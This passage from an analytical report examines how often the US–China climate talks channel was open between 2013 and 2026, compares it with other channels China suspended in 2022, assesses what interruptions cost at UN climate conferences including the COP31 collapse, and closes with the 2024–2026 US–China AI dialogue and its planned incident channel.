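If the reopening is dated to Sunnylands, the channel was no longer open most of the time, and the suspension lasted 15 months instead of 3, too long to call a brief interruption. Under the strictest rule, the 33 other closed months include the slow start after Glasgow as well as the suspension and its aftermath, so they cannot all be blamed on Beijing.

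Under all three rules, changes of president still account for most of the time the channel was closed. Each of the two closures after Trump's inaugurations was longer than the one after Pelosi's visit, even if that one is counted as lasting until Sunnylands.

The 53% average is also misleading because it combines two very different periods. The channel was open on 93% of the 2,839 days in the count when a Democrat was president, or 81% if it reopened at Sunnylands, and on none of the 2,141 days when Trump was. The overall share therefore reflects how long each party held the White House more than how well the channel worked. If the channel stays closed until the next inauguration, on 20 January 2029, the open share since 2013 will have fallen to 46% by then on the most generous of the three rules.

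The present closure began with a change of president, but that may not be the only thing sustaining it. Belinda Schäpe, now at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, told Carbon Brief that Xi's failure to raise climate in Washington in September 2026 showed that China was "looking for partners on this elsewhere". If she is right, an American president who wanted to reopen the channel would find that China needs it less than it did in 2021. China does still have an envoy, though. Liu attended COP30 in November 2025 and criticised the "bad example" of the absent United States, as E&E News' *China's top envoy blasts EU climate goals and Trump's 'bad example'* reports.

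### Contact in the closed months

The work wound down over several years, although the count treats January 2017 as a clean break. In November 2017, as Trump arrived in Beijing for the first time as president, Wagner and Zou, in *What's next for US-China climate cooperation?*, described dozens of ongoing technical exchanges, workshops and joint research projects. Most had continued past the inauguration because their work plans covered several years. The two countries had held their eighth energy efficiency forum in Denver in October. The joint clean energy research centre was still running workshops in all five of its fields, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had helped convene a project on cleaner ports and ships in Tianjin in May.

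Some plans had already failed. In their 2016 statement, the two presidents had looked forward to a summit of low-carbon cities in Boston, but the city's mayor cancelled it because it lacked federal support and later announced an international meeting instead. Wagner and Zou, both former officials or close to government, called such cancellations exceptions. They expected most programmes to continue, "with a low profile if they have to", as long as they had funding.

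Three years later, Barnes, Dai and Luh (2020) reported in *How the US and China Could Renew Cooperation on Climate Change* that the Trump administration had discontinued the ten-year framework and that the research centre did not seem to be producing new studies. They also wrote that the working group had been "terminated". That word suggests a decision, but they gave no date for one and cited no announcement, and the group's disappearance otherwise looks like a lapse.

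A count of technical exchanges would therefore fall gradually after 2017, while the count of official contact falls abruptly. It would probably still reach a low point by 2020. Existing budgets and work plans delayed the effect of the change of president on engineers and researchers by perhaps two or three years. Such a delay is useful to a project close to completion, but the budgets and plans did not produce new projects on the same scale.

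Kerry and Xie also had some contact during the shorter closure of 2022. *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* (Bearak and Friedman 2022) cites a source who said the two met at least three times in the first days of COP27, before the Bali meeting, including once in a VIP room near the main hall. Kerry called these "informal talks" and said he was ready to negotiate. The two men kept talking after they left office, when they could pass on news but could no longer commit their governments to anything. In March 2025, Energy Connects' *China's Envoy Sees Climate Fight Advancing Even Without US* reported that Xie said he had recently heard from Kerry about the American governors and mayors who remained committed to climate action.

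The count also errs in the opposite direction, by overstating how long the channel was open. It includes the eight months between Bali and Kerry's visit to Beijing in July 2023, although the balloon dispute filled much of that time and the envoys produced nothing. It also includes the nine months after Glasgow, when the new working group failed to meet.

### The other seven measures of August 2022

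Climate was one of eight items on the list that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on 5 August 2022, so it can be compared with seven others that have the same cause and starting date. Named sources support the climate and maritime dates below. The other months come from general knowledge of public announcements and are less certain.

| Measure | China's term | First meeting or step afterwards | Months after the announcement |
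|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024 | 25 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 | 17 |
| Maritime safety consultations | Cancelled | April 2024 (UA.News) | 20 |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | Mid-2024 | About 23 |
| Legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended | Not established | – |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | Not established | – |
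| Counternarcotics | Suspended | January 2024 | 18 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | November 2022 (CNN) | 3 |

Regular joint work on climate resumed no sooner than it did on defence policy or drugs. In the table, climate appears to have returned more than a year before any other channel, but its date marks permission to talk, while the dates for most of the other channels mark working meetings. The equivalent for climate is the first session of the working group, on 12 January 2024, in the same month as the defence policy talks and the counternarcotics meeting.

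China's choice between "cancelled" and "suspended" was a poor guide to what followed. All three military channels came back, and one has since proved more durable than the climate talks.

That channel is the maritime consultations, which the two militaries hold under a 1998 agreement. Officers discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft and ways to prevent accidents. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says the meetings stopped in August 2022, resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since.

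The military maritime talks continued after Trump returned to office. The two sides met in April 2025, in the first working-level military talks of his second term, and again in Hawaii that November, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. They met in Hawaii again in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, when they agreed on topics for 2027, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. A separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington two weeks before the Shanghai talks.

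A channel can therefore reopen sooner than another but stay open for less time. In the 52 months after China's announcement, the climate channel was open for 26, or for 14 if it reopened only at Sunnylands. The maritime channel was closed for the first 20 months and then open for about 32. At the end of 2023, the climate channel would have seemed the more durable of the two, but by the end of 2026 that judgment would have seemed mistaken.

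The maritime consultations exist to prevent accidents when ships and aircraft operate close together. China cancelled them while it was holding large military exercises around Taiwan, when the meetings might have been most useful.

### Arms control and science

In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States, this time because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had begun only the previous November. The United States probably wanted them more than China did, since in late 2025 the Pentagon was still calling for more openness about China's nuclear build-up, according to The Straits Times.

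Climate talks continued after China suspended the arms talks in 2024. Podesta and Liu held their working group in Beijing in early September, about seven weeks after the suspension. A dispute over Taiwan can thus close one channel without closing the rest, which suggests that China chooses its measures to fit the offence. It responded with eight measures to a visit in 2022 that it saw as an attack on its sovereignty, but responded to arms sales in 2024 by stopping talks about arms. Knowing that a dispute is about Taiwan is therefore not enough to predict whether China will suspend climate talks. Arms sales to Taiwan recur, and if each one had stopped climate talks, the channel would have been closed for much longer.

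It is unclear whether the arms-control talks have resumed. The declaration that China, Russia and the United States issued in Shenzhen in November 2026 expressed a commitment to strategic stability, but that commitment does not require experts to meet. If the talks are still suspended, they have been stopped for 28 months, longer than any dated stoppage in the table.

The 1979 agreement on science and technology faced a different risk. It runs for a fixed term, usually five years, and ends unless both governments renew or extend it, so it can stop without either one declaring a suspension. When a term ran out in August 2023, they extended it twice for six months while they negotiated. It expired in August 2024, and they renewed it that December for five years with a narrower scope.

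Fortunately for its supporters, the Biden administration signed the renewal about five weeks before leaving office, and the new term, counted from August 2024, runs past the end of Trump's presidency. His administration can still terminate the agreement with notice or leave it unused, but the agreement continues if the administration does nothing. The climate working group, by contrast, needed someone to call its next meeting, and nobody on the American side did so after January 2025.

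### What the early returns had in common

The dates suggest that channels reopened mainly because the presidents met. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali. The defence policy, counternarcotics and climate working groups all met within eleven weeks of the presidents' next meeting, near San Francisco in November 2023, and the maritime consultations followed in April 2024. If the leaders reopened several channels together, the eight measures are closer to two decisions than to eight independent cases, and the gaps of a few weeks or months between channels may reflect little more than scheduling.

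When the two presidents met at Bali, COP27 was already under way, so both climate envoys were in Egypt with their teams and could begin work within two days. The UN calendar would have brought them together that month whatever the presidents decided, an advantage the military channels lacked. This may explain why the climate channel resumed first, but chance could too, since climate would come first one time in eight if eight channels resumed in random order.

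A channel's survival under Trump needs a separate explanation. The obvious one is that his administration wanted the maritime talks but not the climate talks. This would be circular if the only evidence of what it wanted were the meetings themselves, but there is some other evidence for both channels. The Pentagon publicly sought better military communication with China, and Trump ordered a withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. The narcotics channel also fits, since narcotics appeared on China's list of results from the September 2026 summit.

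But the maritime and climate channels differ in other ways too. The maritime talks rest on a standing agreement, follow a twice-yearly schedule and involve serving officers, while political appointees ran the climate group under a joint statement. Any of these differences could have helped the maritime talks survive, and two channels are too few to separate their effects. The climate group might have fared better with a 25-year-old agreement and career officials in charge, or it might equally have stopped in the same week.

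The climate count also rests on very few events. China suspended the talks once in the roughly 7.3 years that the channel was open. If suspensions occur at random and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one suspension every 16 months to one every 290 years or so. The finding about presidents is based on more days but hardly more events. Trump took office twice while the channel was open, and it closed both times. That would happen one time in four even if each inauguration had only an even chance of closing it.

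## What an interruption costs, and what continues without the two governments

Closing the climate channel did harm only if the two governments would otherwise have used it in those months. They may have missed out on joint projects, UN negotiations may have lost the two governments best placed to broker a compromise, and other countries may have done less about their own emissions. These losses are hard to separate from the effects of American policy in general, because the president who closed the channel for longest also cut climate programmes at home and climate aid abroad.

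### Lost joint projects

Li listed seven dialogues and events that the Sunnylands statement promised to start or restart, including an energy efficiency forum, talks on energy policy and technical work on methane. Political disputes had already disrupted many of them once. None could continue as intergovernmental work after the US government stopped taking part in January 2025.

The interruption probably prevented only a small cut in emissions. Carbon capture was the only area with a numerical target, which was at least ten large projects. If ten plants had each captured a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the total would have been 10 million tonnes, or about 0.03% of the world's emissions from fossil fuels. Either country can still build its five plants alone.

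China's methane plan, which missed the date promised at Glasgow, gives some idea of the harm a delay does. Chinese ministries could have published it without any talks, so the suspension did not force them to wait. They may have been slow, or Beijing may have held the plan back until publishing it would earn some credit. Even if the suspension caused the whole delay, the result was that a plan with no national limit on methane came out about a year late.

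Interruptions probably harmed joint research more than official talks. Officials can make up a missed meeting within months, but the joint clean energy research centre, which closed in 2020, had teams and equipment that the two governments could not quickly restore by issuing a later statement. Nobody can count the results those teams would have produced.

### UN conferences with and without the channel

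The case for the channel rests more on its influence over the yearly UN conferences. The table compares eight of them.

| Conference | State of the channel | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| COP21, Paris, 2015 | Open, after two joint presidential statements | Paris Agreement |
| COP24, Katowice, 2018 | Closed, but American negotiators attended | Most of the detailed rules for the Paris Agreement |
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | Open, with a joint declaration during the conference | Decision to phase down coal power |
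| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Closed until the second week | Fund for countries that climate disasters have damaged |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | Open, 16 days after the Sunnylands statement | Call to transition away from fossil fuels |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | Open, a week after Trump's re-election | New finance goal, nothing on fossil fuels |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | Closed, no American delegation | Promise to triple adaptation finance, nothing on fossil fuels |
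| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | Closed, no American delegation | No overall decision |

The three conferences that followed or produced a joint statement have the strongest results on emissions, and observers credit the two governments with part of this. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2017), in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, call the November 2014 joint announcement an important catalyst for Paris. *Paris agreement on climate change* traces the groundwork further back, to American efforts between 2010 and 2015 to assemble a "k-group" that included China. This is a set of countries just large enough to gain from acting together even if nobody else joins. Nuttall, in *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks*, writes that the surprise US–China declaration in Glasgow helped save that summit.

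The comparison is still weaker evidence than it seems. An American president who wants a climate agreement will talk to China, but will also send a strong delegation to the COP and offer money to poorer countries, and any of these could explain a good result. COP29 produced no wording on fossil fuels even though the working group still existed, while COP24 settled most of the Paris rules after the first working group had lapsed.

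COP27 is the closest thing to a fair test, because the American government wanted progress but the US–China channel was closed when the conference opened. In the weeks before, Kevin Mo, who heads a Chinese policy institute, told S&P Global that even renewed talks might not let the two countries push global action forward again. The conference nevertheless adopted an overall decision and created a fund for climate damage, which poorer countries had sought for decades. It did not go beyond Glasgow on fossil fuels, although some 80 countries wanted it to. This suggests that China's suspension at most made the outcome less ambitious. But COP27 is a single case, and Biden and Xi reopened the channel halfway through the conference.

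A joint position can also limit what everyone else achieves, because it is harder to demand more than the two largest emitters have just agreed to. In its declaration with the United States, China promised to "phase down" coal. The draft decision at Glasgow called for a phase-out of coal power, but in the final hours India, with China's support, had it changed to a phase-down.

### From Sunnylands to the Dubai decision

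COP28 allows a closer check, since one can compare the Sunnylands statement with the decision that nearly 200 countries adopted a month later.

The closest match is on the targets for 2035. Kerry and Xie had agreed that their countries' targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. The Dubai decision encouraged every country to file economy-wide targets "covering all greenhouse gases, sectors and categories". Once China had accepted this for itself, other large developing countries had less reason to refuse, so the bilateral talks probably helped here. The decision also softened the request by referring to different national circumstances.

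Both texts include the goal of tripling the world's renewable capacity, but it came from the G20, whose leaders had backed it in September 2023. In the Sunnylands statement, the two largest emitters confirmed that they still supported it. The Dubai decision paired it with a goal of doubling the rate at which energy efficiency improves. Li notes that the Sunnylands statement did not address energy efficiency. Both texts also deal with methane, and the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates held a summit on it in Dubai.

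COP28's best-known phrase, the transition away from fossil fuels, came from negotiations among many governments in Dubai, not from Sunnylands. Kerry and Xie had written only about renewable energy replacing coal, oil and gas in power generation. The conference extended the idea to whole energy systems, which include transport and heating.

Li called the agreement before the conference a form of "insurance" and said that much of the work remained to be done there. This is about right. The agreement made it unlikely that a quarrel between Washington and Beijing would wreck the conference, and it settled one significant point about the next round of targets, but the rest of the outcome depended on other governments.

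### Why COP31 failed

COP31 was due to end on Friday 20 November 2026. On Sunday, almost 50 hours late, its Turkish president, Murat Kurum, accepted that there was no consensus for either of two proposed overall decisions. According to Hindustan Times' *No deal*, this had not happened since Copenhagen in 2009.

Peel and Bowen point out in *Fossil Taboo* that countries have regularly agreed on such decisions since Glasgow but do not have to. The earlier failure, in Copenhagen, also happened with both governments taking part. Obama and the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, drafted an accord with Brazil, India and South Africa, but the full conference agreed only to take note of it.

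The immediate cause of the collapse in Antalya was a dispute over whether the text should mention fossil fuels. Paddison and Freedman's *Collapse at COP31 as countries fail to agree* reports that the first draft called for an "immediate transition away from fossil fuels", but every later version left fossil fuels out. *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse*, a Reuters report carried by MarineLink, describes a fixed Saudi position that the text must not mention fossil fuels and should promote carbon capture. Around 130 countries backed a letter demanding the opposite. The Turkish and Australian chairs instead offered support for electrification, which, according to Peel and Bowen, seemed to satisfy Saudi Arabia.

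The parties that rejected the final text, which were the European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and several island states, wanted it to go further. China was ready to accept it, despite reservations, as a signal that countries could still cooperate, according to ABC Color's *China, dispuesta a apoyar el borrador de la COP31* (2026). India, speaking for a group of developing countries, was also ready to accept it.

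But the dispute was not new. Gulf News' *Why did COP31 collapse, and what happens to global climate action now?* notes that the final agreements at COP29 and COP30 did not mention fossil fuels either. COP31 produced no agreement because more countries this time preferred that to another weak one. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said on the last Saturday that there would be "a good deal" or "no deal".

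The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, probably hardened the Saudi position. The Straits Times' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP31 failure*, an AFP report, cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that the Saudi economy would shrink 3.3% in 2026 after growing 4.6% in 2025. Oil provided 52% of the government's income in the first nine months of the year. Anna Jacobs, an analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute, expected the kingdom to rely on oil for longer because the war had hurt the tourism and aviation industries meant to replace oil.

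The effect of the war on countries that import oil was less clear. The Hindustan Times editorial *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* says the oil price shock led many governments to put energy security ahead of the transition. But using less oil can also make a country more secure. Kurum promoted electrification for this reason after the war blocked shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Grist's *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'*. The war helps explain why Saudi Arabia refused to give way, but not why the other side also refused.

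Many delegations also blamed the hosts. Negotiators from several regions told Reuters that Saudi officials had regular access to the chairs while other groups struggled to get meetings. The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* reports that the threat of a walkout led the chairs to bring the EU and Saudi Arabia together on the Saturday, already a day after the planned close.

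Several negotiators gave another reason. They said Saudi Arabia was stronger because the United States was absent and no longer coordinated closely with China. Singapore's environment minister, Grace Fu, told MarineLink that without one or two major players the boundaries of the discussion "have become less clear". James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean group, complained in The Straits Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on the collapse of COP31?* that no party had "sufficient gravitas" to bring the sides together. Nuttall heard from several people in Antalya that a constructive American president can rally China and Saudi Arabia in a way that Europe cannot.

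These people know the negotiations well and come from different regions. But the United States was also absent from COP30, with the channel closed, and that conference still adopted an overall decision. The absence alone therefore cannot have caused the failure, though it may have left nobody able to prevent it once the war and the Europeans' refusal had made a compromise harder.

If the United States had attended, the Trump administration's delegation would probably have supported Saudi Arabia. Negotiators who missed the Americans were thinking of the earlier government that John Kerry represented.

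The two governments did agree on energy that week. Trump, Xi and Putin issued the Shenzhen declaration on oil products the day before the conference was due to close. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who chaired the negotiations, responded by defending China as constructive and very active, according to ABC Color's *Presidencia de COP31 defiende rol constructivo de China* (2026). Beijing had sent its vice-president, Han Zheng, and several ministers. There is no sign that the declaration changed anyone's vote, but it does show that an understanding between Washington and Beijing helps the climate only if the two governments want it to.

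The failure hurt the poorest countries most. Mail & Guardian reports that the promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035 still stands, but that countries could not agree on the baseline for the increase. They postponed this question until COP32 in Addis Ababa, along with work on mountain regions and on what to do once warming passes 1.5°C. The failure probably had little effect on investment. Chris Dodwell of Impax Asset Management told The Straits Times that he no longer thought COP decisions influenced it much, because the economics of clean energy now drove the transition.

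### Did other countries do less?

When Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, some researchers expected it to do little harm. Luke Kemp, then at the Australian National University, set out four risks in *Why the Paris climate agreement might be better off without the US* (2017): the United States might miss its target, cut its climate finance, encourage other countries to leave, or obstruct the negotiations. He argued that membership would not reduce the first two risks, since the Paris Agreement could not make Trump cut emissions or pay, and that a hostile member could do more damage inside the agreement than outside it. In *Better out than in*, a commentary in *Nature Climate Change*, he added that continued membership would give a reluctant administration more leverage.

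Kemp compared having Trump inside the agreement with having him outside it, so his argument is of little use for judging the harm of losing an American government that wants to cooperate. That loss is what usually happens when the channel closes after an election.

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf asked about that larger change in an article based on reasoning, without a statistical test. They thought American emissions would stay flat or keep falling, because gas and renewable power were displacing coal whatever the federal government did. They also expected other countries to keep their pledges, because governments had based them mostly on domestic considerations that an American exit did not remove, such as cleaner air, energy security and new industries.

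Urpelainen and Van de Graaf worried much more about climate finance. The United States had provided about $2.7 billion a year in 2013 and 2014, more than a tenth of all public climate finance from developed countries. It had also promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate projects, but had paid only $1 billion. The unpaid $2 billion was about a fifth of the fund's budget. Many developing countries had made part of their climate pledges conditional on outside help, so Urpelainen and Van de Graaf feared that a drop in funding would lead to weaker pledges later.

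Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, reached a gloomier result with a computer model of 162 actors, with the EU counted as one. Leaving out some detail, each country in the model pledges

w + r × (p + d)/2.

Here w is what the country would do anyway, p is what others promise, weighted by their emissions and by how much they are believed, and d is what others seem to have delivered. The reciprocity parameter r, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the country responds to p and d.

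A simplified case shows why r matters so much. Suppose that all countries have the same w and r, keep their promises and trust each other. Then p and d both equal the average pledge x, so that x = w + rx, and therefore

x = w/(1 − r).

If a country with 12% of emissions, roughly the American share, stops contributing for good, the others respond to only 88% of the former effort, and their average pledge drops to w/(1 − 0.88r). If r is 0.9, the average pledge falls by about half, from 10w to 4.8w. If r is 0.5, it falls from 2w to 1.8w, and if r is zero, it stays at w.

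In the full model, the United States returns after one or two presidential terms. Sælen and colleagues ran the model with more than a million combinations of assumptions and counted the runs that kept total emissions within a budget for 2°C of warming. When countries never weakened their pledges, 0.64% of runs stayed within the budget if the United States did not withdraw, 0.33% if it was absent for one term, and 0.12% if it was absent for two. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. They show only that, under the model's assumptions, a one-term absence cuts the already small number of successful runs by about half, and a two-term absence cuts it by about four-fifths.

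In the model, the harm to other countries' efforts overtakes the direct effect on American emissions only around 2040, because countries revise their targets every five years and take years more to carry them out. A lack of visible reactions by 2026 would therefore not refute the model. But the model excludes negative values of r, which would represent other countries making up for the United States. It also leaves out states, cities and companies. The United States withdrew, returned and withdrew again, and neither of the model's scenarios matches that sequence.

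Both studies measure what happens when the United States stops making an effort, rather than the effect of the US–China channel. Because that is a larger loss than closing the channel alone, their results are best read as an upper limit on the harm that closing it might do.

As Urpelainen and Van de Graaf had expected, no other country left the Paris Agreement during the first US exit. Their concern about money looks better founded since the second exit. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) cites an analysis showing that pledges of climate finance had fallen by 70% as countries met in Antalya. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for a warmer climate, raised $50 million there, a sixth of its yearly target, according to Grist. The American exit is only part of the explanation, since European governments were also moving money to defence because of the war in Ukraine.

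### China's target for 2035

China's 2035 target is the most direct evidence of how China acts when its climate channel with the United States is interrupted. In September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered the second US withdrawal, Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035 and raise its wind and solar capacity to more than six times the 2020 level. He did so without a matching American announcement, whereas in 2014 he and Obama had announced their countries' targets together.

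China evidently did not need a partner to set a target. It is harder to say whether it would have set a more ambitious one with a partner. The target was cautious, and Xi did not say what the peak would be, so the emissions allowed in 2035 are uncertain. A government that expects no matching effort has one more reason to promise only what it is sure of achieving, but Chinese leaders have long preferred targets they can beat.

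Even a small influence on that figure would matter more than the joint projects. China produces nearly 30% of the world's greenhouse gases, so one extra percentage point in its target would amount to about 150 million tonnes a year, 15 times as much as the ten imagined carbon capture plants. If interruptions have raised emissions substantially, it is probably by leaving targets slightly lower than they might have been, an effect nobody can observe.

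China did not take over the American role at the UN either. The Japan Times' *Why China isn't filling climate leadership void after U.S. retreat* (2025) reports that its diplomats at COP30 concentrated on opposing trade barriers to its solar, wind and battery exports, and declined to invest in Brazil's rainforest fund. An analysis in Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, is more favourable, citing a Brazilian diplomat who said China had helped settle the agenda before the talks began and another diplomat who saw China becoming a guarantor of the climate system. Both accounts can be true. China helped the meeting take place and defended its own industries, but it did not pay for other countries or press them to go further, which American governments had sometimes done.

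### States, cities and universities

California has maintained its own relations with Beijing through four presidential terms. It signed a climate agreement with China's planning commission in 2013 and another with the science ministry in June 2017, days after Trump announced the first withdrawal. It signed a third with the environment ministry in April 2022. China's list of countermeasures that August did not include any of these agreements, and Newsom signed another with the planning commission on his trip to China in October 2023.

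These agreements can keep officials in touch and pass on experience with carbon markets, air pollution and electric vehicles. They are not binding, because American states cannot make treaties, and California cannot commit the other 49. The federal government can also take away some of what the state has to offer, as it did in 2025 when Congress and Trump revoked California's permission to phase out sales of new petrol cars. State governments change too. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, and his successor will decide how much time to spend on China.

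At COP31 the most visible Americans came from America Is All In, a coalition of mostly Democratic governors, mayors, other local officials and members of Congress. It brought about 120 delegates, more than many countries did, and its pavilion drew some of the largest crowds. A report by the coalition and the University of Maryland found that existing state policies, market trends and cheaper technology could cut American emissions by as much as 46% below their 2005 level by 2035. The Biden administration's target for that year was 61–66%. By the coalition's optimistic figure, the states and the market could deliver most of that cut but would fall 15 to 20 percentage points short.

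The delegates could reassure other governments that many Americans still supported climate action, but they could not offer Saudi Arabia a promise in return for a concession or replace the federal government's share of climate finance.

Universities also link the two countries, though less visibly. Jerry Brown, Newsom's predecessor, helped found the California-China Climate Institute in 2019, during the first long break in government talks. The institute is based at Berkeley and works with a climate institute at Tsinghua University that Xie Zhenhua led, so Xie already had American contacts when the governments resumed talks in 2021. Like the envoys' friendship, such ties can speed up a restart but cannot cause one. Researchers on both sides also need visas, funding and their governments' tolerance.

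### What China sells

Trade in clean technology is the largest activity that continues without the channel, and it does not depend on diplomatic goodwill. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air calculates that the clean-energy equipment China exported in 2025 will, once installed, help developing countries avoid 257 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as France emits, according to The Straits Times.

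The estimate depends on what the equipment displaces. A solar panel that replaces a diesel generator avoids emissions at once, while one that meets new demand avoids them only if the buyer would otherwise have burned fuel. Still, even half of 257 million tonnes is far more than the working group's joint projects could plausibly have avoided.

Chinese companies sell these goods to make money, and their government supports them because they bring jobs and influence. This makes the trade more durable than a joint statement, since neither an American election nor a visit to Taiwan removes the motive. Tariffs and bans can shrink it, as the American ban on solar products from Xinjiang did in one market. Sales also depend on buyers who can pay or borrow. Exports cannot replace adaptation finance, because a sea wall or a flood warning system earns no revenue. Nor does the sale of cheap solar panels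 oblige anyone to close a coal plant.

Other governments have begun organising without the two largest emitters, or with only one of them. Peel and Bowen report that more than 75 countries, including China and the members of the EU, signed a pledge in Antalya to raise electricity's share of final energy use from about 23% to 35% by 2035. Fifty-seven countries attended a first conference on moving away from fossil fuels in Colombia earlier in 2026, and Tuvalu's climate minister expects about 90 at the next one. These groups can act without waiting for Saudi Arabia to agree, but for the same reason their agreements do not bind the countries that produce most of the oil.

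### How much depended on the channel

Most of the effort to cut emissions never depended on the diplomatic channel between the two governments. China built its solar industry and set its 2035 target for its own reasons. In the United States, cheap gas, renewable power and state policies account for much of the reduction in emissions.

The US–China channel mattered more to what nearly 200 governments could agree on. It helped produce the Paris Agreement and the wording on 2035 targets at COP28, and its absence was probably one reason nobody could rescue COP31. Climate finance depended on Washington but hardly on the channel, since a US president could pay into the Green Climate Fund without speaking to Beijing.

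Supporters of the channel sometimes claim both that it was indispensable and that climate action has carried on well without it, which is difficult to reconcile. If countries respond strongly to what others do, the joint statements were worth a great deal and each interruption has done damage that will grow for decades. If they respond weakly, the interruptions did little harm, but the statements also achieved little. China's conduct since January 2025 suggests a weak response on domestic targets. The conditional pledges of poorer countries suggest a stronger one, though these countries are mostly waiting for money.

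## What the US–China AI dialogue of 2024–2026 rests on

The two governments' agreements on AI, like those on climate, have so far mostly been agreements to talk. They met once under Biden, in May 2024, and at least once under Trump, in September 2026, when they also promised to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Each government's version of the announcement devotes three sentences to the dialogue and the channel.

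### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them at a meeting near San Francisco. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

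No second round seems to have followed in the eight months before Biden left office. The Geneva talks had thus begun to lapse under the president who started them, so the change of government in January 2025 cannot fully explain why they stopped. Different people were in charge when officials met again in September 2026, about 28 months after Geneva. That meeting started a new series rather than continuing the Geneva talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

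When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they made a narrower statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own account of the meeting, and neither is known to have withdrawn it after January 2025. But the statement did not require meetings, reports or inspections, so outsiders cannot tell whether both armed forces still follow it.

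### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced firmer results on trade than on AI. He and Xi chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, two standing bodies of officials. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

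Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi came to Washington in September. Trump was less keen, and wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call at the White House for the development of AI to stay under human control.

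On the afternoon of 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". The White House did not publish its fact sheet until late that night, and the Chinese government published its text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
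|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are small. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Beijing then published a text without it. This difference is trivial, but it shows how easily two governments can describe the same conversation differently when they sign no joint document.

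They also differ on what the talks are for. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who called them an "intergovernmental dialogue" and a pathway to global governance of AI. He wanted the United Nations to have a central role in that governance. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Voice of America. The two governments can hold useful talks about accidents without settling this difference, but they would have trouble agreeing on what the talks should lead to.

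### The November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to use the next round to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

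Chinese expectations were more procedural. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites a person connected with the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The commentary, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what they had yet to decide:

- which risks count as major, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
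- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information;
- what happens if a government fails to report one.

By this account, the September agreement left nearly everything about how the channel would work to the next meeting, so it matters whether that meeting happened.

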